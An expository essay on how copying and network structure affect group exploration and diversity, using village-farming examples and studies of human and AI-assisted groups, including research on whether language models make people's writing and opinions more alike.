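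The search also produced unequal influence. The simulated communities had a Gini coefficient of 0.69, where 0 means that everyone has equal influence and 1 means that one person has all of it. Louis and Dubova calculated values from 0.63 to 0.80 for citations in five real fields. The similarity is weak evidence that real scientists behave like the simulated ones, because citations can become unequal for many other reasons. For example, older papers have had longer to collect them.

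The main result depends on several assumptions. The most important is probably that scientists judge theories by data they already have. In a real field, a rival can test a theory on new observations, and researchers often set aside some data for such tests. Both practices would narrow the gap between perceived and actual success, though they would not by themselves restore variety. Each simulated scientist can also hold only one theory at a time, so adopting part of another means giving up part of their own. A real scientist can use the leading theory at work while developing a different one on the side. Within each simulation, everyone also has the same degree of success bias. A community where some people follow success and others ignore it might keep both benefits, but Louis and Dubova did not test this.

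Since the settings were random, the simulations are good evidence that success bias causes these effects in the model. They don't show how large the effects are in physics or medicine, or whether they occur there at all. Louis and Dubova admit that the results "may have little application to the real world", because nobody knows how complex the real world is or how well scientists' theories can represent it.

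Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the group needs. A field looking for one excellent theory loses a lot if its best theories get worse, but a few bad ones may do it little harm. In a village that prepares cassava, one careless cook can poison a family, so raising the worst cooks to an ordinary standard may matter more than finding a slightly better recipe.

### Agreement before and after the search

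The members of a group can all believe the same thing because it is true. When farmers share their evidence, they end up agreeing because they have found the right crop. Nearly everyone who has looked into it agrees that cassava can contain cyanide, and the village would gain nothing from having a few people who doubted it.

Agreement is a problem when people reach it before looking at enough alternatives. Suppose again that the payoffs of methods are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If twenty farmers each try a different method and then all switch to the best, their expected payoff is 20/21, or about 0.95. If only two farmers try different methods and the other eighteen copy whichever did better, everyone's expected payoff is 2/3, assuming the farmer who did worse also switches. In both cases all twenty farmers end up using one method, so counting the methods in use would not distinguish the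 two cases.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) uses the term "transient diversity" for a supply of independently produced solutions that lasts long enough for the group to compare them, which the second village lacked. Some variety is still useful afterwards if conditions may change, since farmers who all grow one crop will be slow to notice that another has become better.

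### Asking the same few AI models

People who take answers from the same language model are in effect copying one demonstrator, and recent studies have measured whether this makes their work more alike. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) collected very short stories and hypotheses about puzzles such as why the stars might be disappearing. In most arrangements, answers became less varied as the share produced with one AI model rose, and the drop was steepest when people used the model's answer as it was. But when the model only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Using several models also made answers more varied in most cases. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, describes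 de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity when people created things with AI. Part of the increase may be in style. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, in which writing styles became more alike after ChatGPT appeared but the overall meaning did not change.

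There is less evidence that people's beliefs are becoming alike. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The six models shifted opinions on policy in similar ways, which could in principle make people's opinions more alike. Yet the spread of opinions rose slightly, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the difference from the control group could be due to chance. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversations with a chatbot barely changed people's opinions, while the chatbot's stated opinions moved a long way towards theirs. If chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, they may preserve differences of opinion, though for a poor reason. Both experiments measured the effect of short conversations, so they can't rule out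 that people who consult the same models for years will slowly come to believe the same things.

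## Arranging who copies whom so that a group keeps exploring

A village can keep more variety in its methods by limiting whose fields each farmer sees. If a hundred farmers can all see every field, a good method can reach everyone in a single season. If they farm in a ring around a lake, and each sees only the fields on either side, the method takes fifty seasons to reach the far shore. Meanwhile, farmers there keep working on their own methods and may find something better. If they don't, they will have gone up to fifty seasons without the good method.

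### Fewer connections

The delay helps more with some problems than with others. Suppose a farmer has to choose how far apart to plant his crops and how much to water them, and his earnings depend on the combination.

| | Little water | Much water |
|---|---|---|
| Plants close together | 50 | 30 |
| Plants far apart | 30 | 80 |

A farmer who plants close together and waters little earns 50. If he changes only one of these habits he drops to 30, so he changes back and never finds the combination that earns 80. A neighbour who plants far apart and waters little earns 30, and could reach 80 by watering more. But if he sees the first farmer earning 50, he may copy him and get stuck too. Researchers call a problem "rugged" when it has several combinations that any single change would make worse.

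In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of agents working on rugged problems, where each agent copied the best performer it could see. Groups in which every agent could see all the others did better at first, but groups in which agents could see only their nearest neighbours found better solutions in the long run.

Five years later, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite with real people. *Collaborative learning in networks* describes their 256 online experiments with groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, players chose a point on a map with hidden payoffs and could see three other players' choices and earnings. Mason and Watts used eight networks that differed in the average number of steps between players. Groups with shorter paths, where information spread faster, earned more even on complicated maps.

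*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) re-analysed 232 of these games. Its estimate implies that players in the fastest network earned about 8 points a round more than those in the slowest. Chance is an unlikely explanation if each game counts separately (*p* = 0.01), but the evidence is weaker if one compares only the averages of the eight networks (*p* = 0.08).

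Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that both results can be right, depending on how people copy. They simulated 100 agents on rugged problems. In each round, an agent looked at the solutions of three or nine of its contacts and picked either the best or the most common. The agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its own. Otherwise, the agent tried changing one part of its own solution.

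When agents copied the best solution, slow networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but when they copied the most common one, fast networks did better, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Barkoczi and Galesic suggest using the network to offset how quickly copying makes a group agree. Copying the best solution brings quick agreement, so a slow network helps to keep some variety, while copying the most common solution brings slow agreement, so a fast network helps good ideas to spread.

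Agents that looked at only three contacts and picked the most common solution did best in the long run. Suppose 40% of an agent's contacts use one method and the rest all use different ones. An agent that looks at nine contacts will see the common method at least twice 93% of the time, compared with 35% for an agent that looks at three. When the agent that looks at three sees three different methods, none is the most common, so it works on its own solution instead. On simple problems with a single peak, picking the best solution was faster and just as safe.

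This kind of conformity is much safer than following a crowd in an information cascade, because each agent compares payoffs before it switches. It might explain Mason and Watts's result. Their players were much more likely to copy a choice if two or three of their contacts had made it, but nobody knows exactly what rule the players followed.

Another possible explanation is that people do more than copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills, where each agent could see some possible improvements that the others couldn't. An agent could copy a better solution or ask its contacts what they would do in its position. On rugged problems, groups that only copied had a better average solution than the same agents working alone, but their best solution was worse. Groups that mostly copied did better in slow networks, while groups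 that mostly asked for help did better in fast ones.

Asking for help had a drawback too. The best agents got further ahead, but the others couldn't adopt what they found, so the worst ended up lower than in groups that copied. Groups did well on both counts if they asked for help first and copied later. This is harder outside the simulation, where the agents' advice was always correct and took no time to give. A farmer could do the same by asking his neighbours what they would change on his land before looking at what they do on theirs.

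Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether faster or slower networks work better. In the data science competition run for *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups with slow networks beat groups with fast ones in every trial. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), where people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores, the best network depended on the problem.

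Where people start may matter more than whose results they can see. In a study by He and colleagues, groups of 16 copies of a language model played a version of the map game. The copies picked the exact centre of the map on 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so they learned almost nothing from each other's first results. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points. The study used a single model, and copies of other models may not all start in the centre. A village could get some of this benefit with little effort by asking newcomers to choose a first crop before they see what others are growing.

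### Small groups that meet later

Limiting contact may help most when a group has to combine ideas from different lines of work. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with 144 students in Montpellier, who played in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two routes. To get past the third level, a group needed the third ingredient from both routes.

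In half of the 24 groups, each player could see the other five players' results after every attempt. The other groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players could see only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts.

| | Everyone connected | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Found the third ingredient on route A | 50% | 92% |
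| Found the third ingredient on route B | 33% | 67% |
| Found both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. But once somebody had made progress on one route, the rest of the group followed, and the early steps of the other route looked like a waste of time. On average these groups made their best remedy after only 35 attempts and found nothing better in the remaining 37. The pairs were just as keen to copy success, but they had fewer people to copy.

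Seven of the twelve groups of pairs found both ingredients, while none of the fully connected groups did, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Separation doesn't guarantee variety, though. In three of the five groups of pairs that failed, all three pairs took the same route, which would happen a quarter of the time if each pair chose by tossing a coin. A village could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance which group tries what.

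Derex and Boyd also designed the game so that only a combination of the two routes could succeed. They think this explains why their result differs from Mason and Watts's. A player who is stuck on a map can jump anywhere in one move, but in the remedy game, a player who had followed route A had to start again from the bottom of route B.

Nobody in the game could forget an ingredient, but outside the laboratory, small groups may also lose skills when the few people who have them die or leave. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best, and *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reached that conclusion with a computer model. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a similar trade-off in another simulation. When agents had more neighbours, they reached higher levels on average, but the group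 discovered fewer different things.

### Giving up on a good idea too early

The agents in these simulations knew exactly how good each solution was. Scientists have to judge from results that depend partly on luck, so a few unlucky experiments can end research on a good idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this danger in 2007. Each scientist in his model uses whichever of two methods she thinks is better, and sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Everyone already knows how often the old method works, so only those who use the new one produce new evidence. If they all give it up, they will get no more evidence that could change their minds.

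Suppose an old crop succeeds in half of all trials and a new one in 60%, but the farmers don't know the new crop's success rate. They test it one plot at a time and give up for good if failures ever outnumber successes by three. If the whole village keeps one shared tally, it has a 30% chance of eventually giving up on the better crop. If two halves of the village keep separate tallies, each half has the same 30% chance of giving up, but the chance that both do is only 9%.

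The separation helps only if the two halves eventually share what they learn. Otherwise, 30% of the halves still give up on the new crop on average. If one half keeps growing it and later shows the other its results, everyone can switch.

Zollman compared scientists who all heard from each other with scientists arranged in a ring, who each heard from only two colleagues. Those in the ring took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method. In a 2010 paper, he found that strong initial opinions could have a similar effect, because stubborn scientists keep testing a method after a few bad results. But scientists who are both stubborn and poorly connected may disagree for so long that the benefit disappears.

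One of Zollman's examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 found none in the stomach, and most people dropped the idea until it proved right in the 1980s. If fewer researchers had heard about the 1954 study, or if more had distrusted it, some might have kept looking, though we can't know whether they would have found the bacteria sooner.

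Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, each ran small experiments, or the two methods were almost equally good. On easier problems, scientists who all heard from each other were about as likely to be right as those with fewer connections, and they agreed sooner.

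In the village example, if the farmers plant 100 plots of the new crop each season before they look at the tally, the chance that they ever give it up falls from 30% to about 1%. Keeping the farmers apart could then reduce the danger very little further. A field should therefore consider running larger experiments before it tries to keep its scientists apart. When two methods are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one also does less harm per use, although the harm can add up if millions of patients receive the worse method.

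### Breaks from each other

Group members can also see everyone's work, but only some of the time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, had people in groups of three look for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, with 17 attempts at each map. Some saw the other two members' latest routes on every attempt after the first, some on every third attempt, and some never.

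In a second set of trials, players could also reload their own best route with one click. The last column of the table shows how often these groups found the shortest route.

| Saw others' routes | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route | Found it when players could reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 21.4 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third time | 27.5 | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 30.5 | 44.1% | 38.1% |

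Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact, and their average route was just as good. They had a better average route than people who worked alone. They also found the shortest route slightly more often than people who worked alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

When group members had been working separately, even the person with the best route improved more after seeing the others' routes. A worse route may still go through one corner of the map in the right order, and the person with the best route can copy that part. People in constant contact had less to copy because their routes were already similar.

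Letting players reload their best route removed most of this advantage. It raised the average quality of routes, but players tried fewer new ones. A farmer who reuses last year's method every season has the same problem, even if he never copies a neighbour.

Occasional contact is easier to arrange than a new network, since villagers only have to decide how often to meet. The experiment doesn't show how long the breaks should be, because it tested only one interval and each map took less than 15 minutes. Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit from occasional contact on simple problems, or on problems where part of a good solution is useless without the rest.

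### Heavy copying with steady progress

A group can also improve for a long time while nearly everyone copies the leader, as in the programming contests mentioned earlier. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analysed almost 48,000 entries to 19 of these contests, each lasting a week. On a scale where 1 means identical code, half of all entries had a similarity of more than 0.9 to the leader at the time. By the end of a contest, the best program scored on average 40 times better than the first.

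The study divides attempted improvements into "tweaks", which keep most of the leader's code, and "leaps", which keep little of it. Most leaps failed, often badly, and 16 tweaks took the lead for every leap that did. But the average successful leap improved the score about eleven times as much as the average successful tweak, so leaps produced about 40% of the total improvement even though they made up only one in 17 of the successful changes.

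Copying also combined many people's ideas. Entrants typically took code from about three recent programs. Those programs had also borrowed from others, so the average entry contained lines that went back to 49 original ones.

Meanwhile, the entries became less varied, and contestants didn't always end up with the best possible program. A promising new approach had to compete with a leading entry that dozens of people had already improved, so others might ignore the new approach before anyone had fixed its flaws. Nobody ran the same contests without copying, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with less of it. In 13 of the contests, people first worked without access to each other's entries, which may have produced some of the different ideas they later combined.

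Unlike people in a village, entrants in the contests saw exact scores and lost only some time when a leap failed. An organisation that wants people to attempt leaps therefore has to limit how much they lose when they fail.

### Saying whose opinion it is

People can also copy an opinion without hiding the evidence behind it. In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis argues that someone who disagrees with better-informed people should generally adopt their view, even if his own reasoning still seems right to him. An argument is no more likely to be correct because it is his own, and people who are wrong usually find their own arguments convincing too.

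Suppose an expert grower is right about crops 80% of the time and a newcomer 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The expert favours pineapple and the newcomer's own evidence favours maize. When they disagree like this, the expert is right 73% of the time, so the newcomer should believe pineapple is probably better.

Now suppose there are six such newcomers, each with separate evidence for maize. Each compares his evidence with the expert's opinion, sensibly defers, and says "pineapple". A visitor hears seven people recommend pineapple. But if she could combine the expert's opinion with the six pieces of evidence, she would conclude that there is a 74% chance that maize is better. As in an information cascade, the newcomers' sensible choices have hidden the village's best evidence from her.

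Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes a real case of this kind in *The problem of graceful deference*. In 2016 Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory to help reduce the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. When people asked why, Benson-Tilsen gave a technical argument, but the main reason was that Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on it. Many others in the field deferred to Yudkowsky too. In Benson-Tilsen's view, relying on the same person's judgement led them all to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build such AI.

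Benson-Tilsen suggests that people can keep deferring to others if they say that they are doing so. Someone who hears "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X" knows that this is one person's opinion and can check whether Yudkowsky really holds it. People may be reluctant to say this because they feel they ought to have their own reasons. Benson-Tilsen suspects that, on moral questions they haven't thought about, people sometimes make up reasons for a borrowed view, which makes a consensus look stronger than it is.

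The researcher Wei Dai objected that people who planned to spend their careers on this risk could have studied the strategic questions themselves. Dai had noticed at the time several of what he considered Yudkowsky's mistakes. Benson-Tilsen replied that any one of those questions could take a whole career, and that the essay was about limiting the harm from deference that will happen anyway. Both agree that many people deferred too much. The essay relies on one person's view of one field, so it explains how such a failure can happen better than it shows how common the failure is.

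If people say that they borrowed their view from the expert, a visitor won't count the expert's opinion seven times, but she still won't know that six people have evidence for maize. To show her that, they also need to report their own impression separately from their final belief. Lewis distinguishes between what a person would believe "by my lights" and what he believes "all things considered". A newcomer could say, "My own trial points to maize, but I think pineapple is probably better because the expert does." He can then act on the expert's view while others learn from his trial.

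This habit would also have helped the newcomer in the earlier example from Eyster and Rabin, who had to infer what six farmers' trials had shown from their opinions. It takes some discipline, because a person who already knows the expert's view may interpret his own trial to fit it. He can reduce this bias by writing down his impression before he asks anyone else.

When the combined evidence doesn't settle a question, it may be better to leave the question open. Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, simulated agents that merged their beliefs in pairs. When two agents' beliefs differed a lot, they kept every possibility that either had considered. Some of this vagueness made the group more accurate if most of its members had started with the wrong belief.

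Honest reports still don't produce new evidence if everyone plants the same crop. Suppose twelve farmers are each 75% sure that pineapple is better than maize. The better crop earns 100 a season and the other earns 80, and one season of trying maize is enough to show which is better. A farmer who tries it expects to lose 10 that season. If maize turns out to be better, all twelve can switch, so each expects to gain 5 in every later season. If only one season follows the trial, the farmer's expected gain of 5 doesn't cover his expected loss of 10, but the twelve together expect to gain 60 in that season. If each of his eleven neighbours paid him 1 to plant maize, all twelve would expect to come out ahead.
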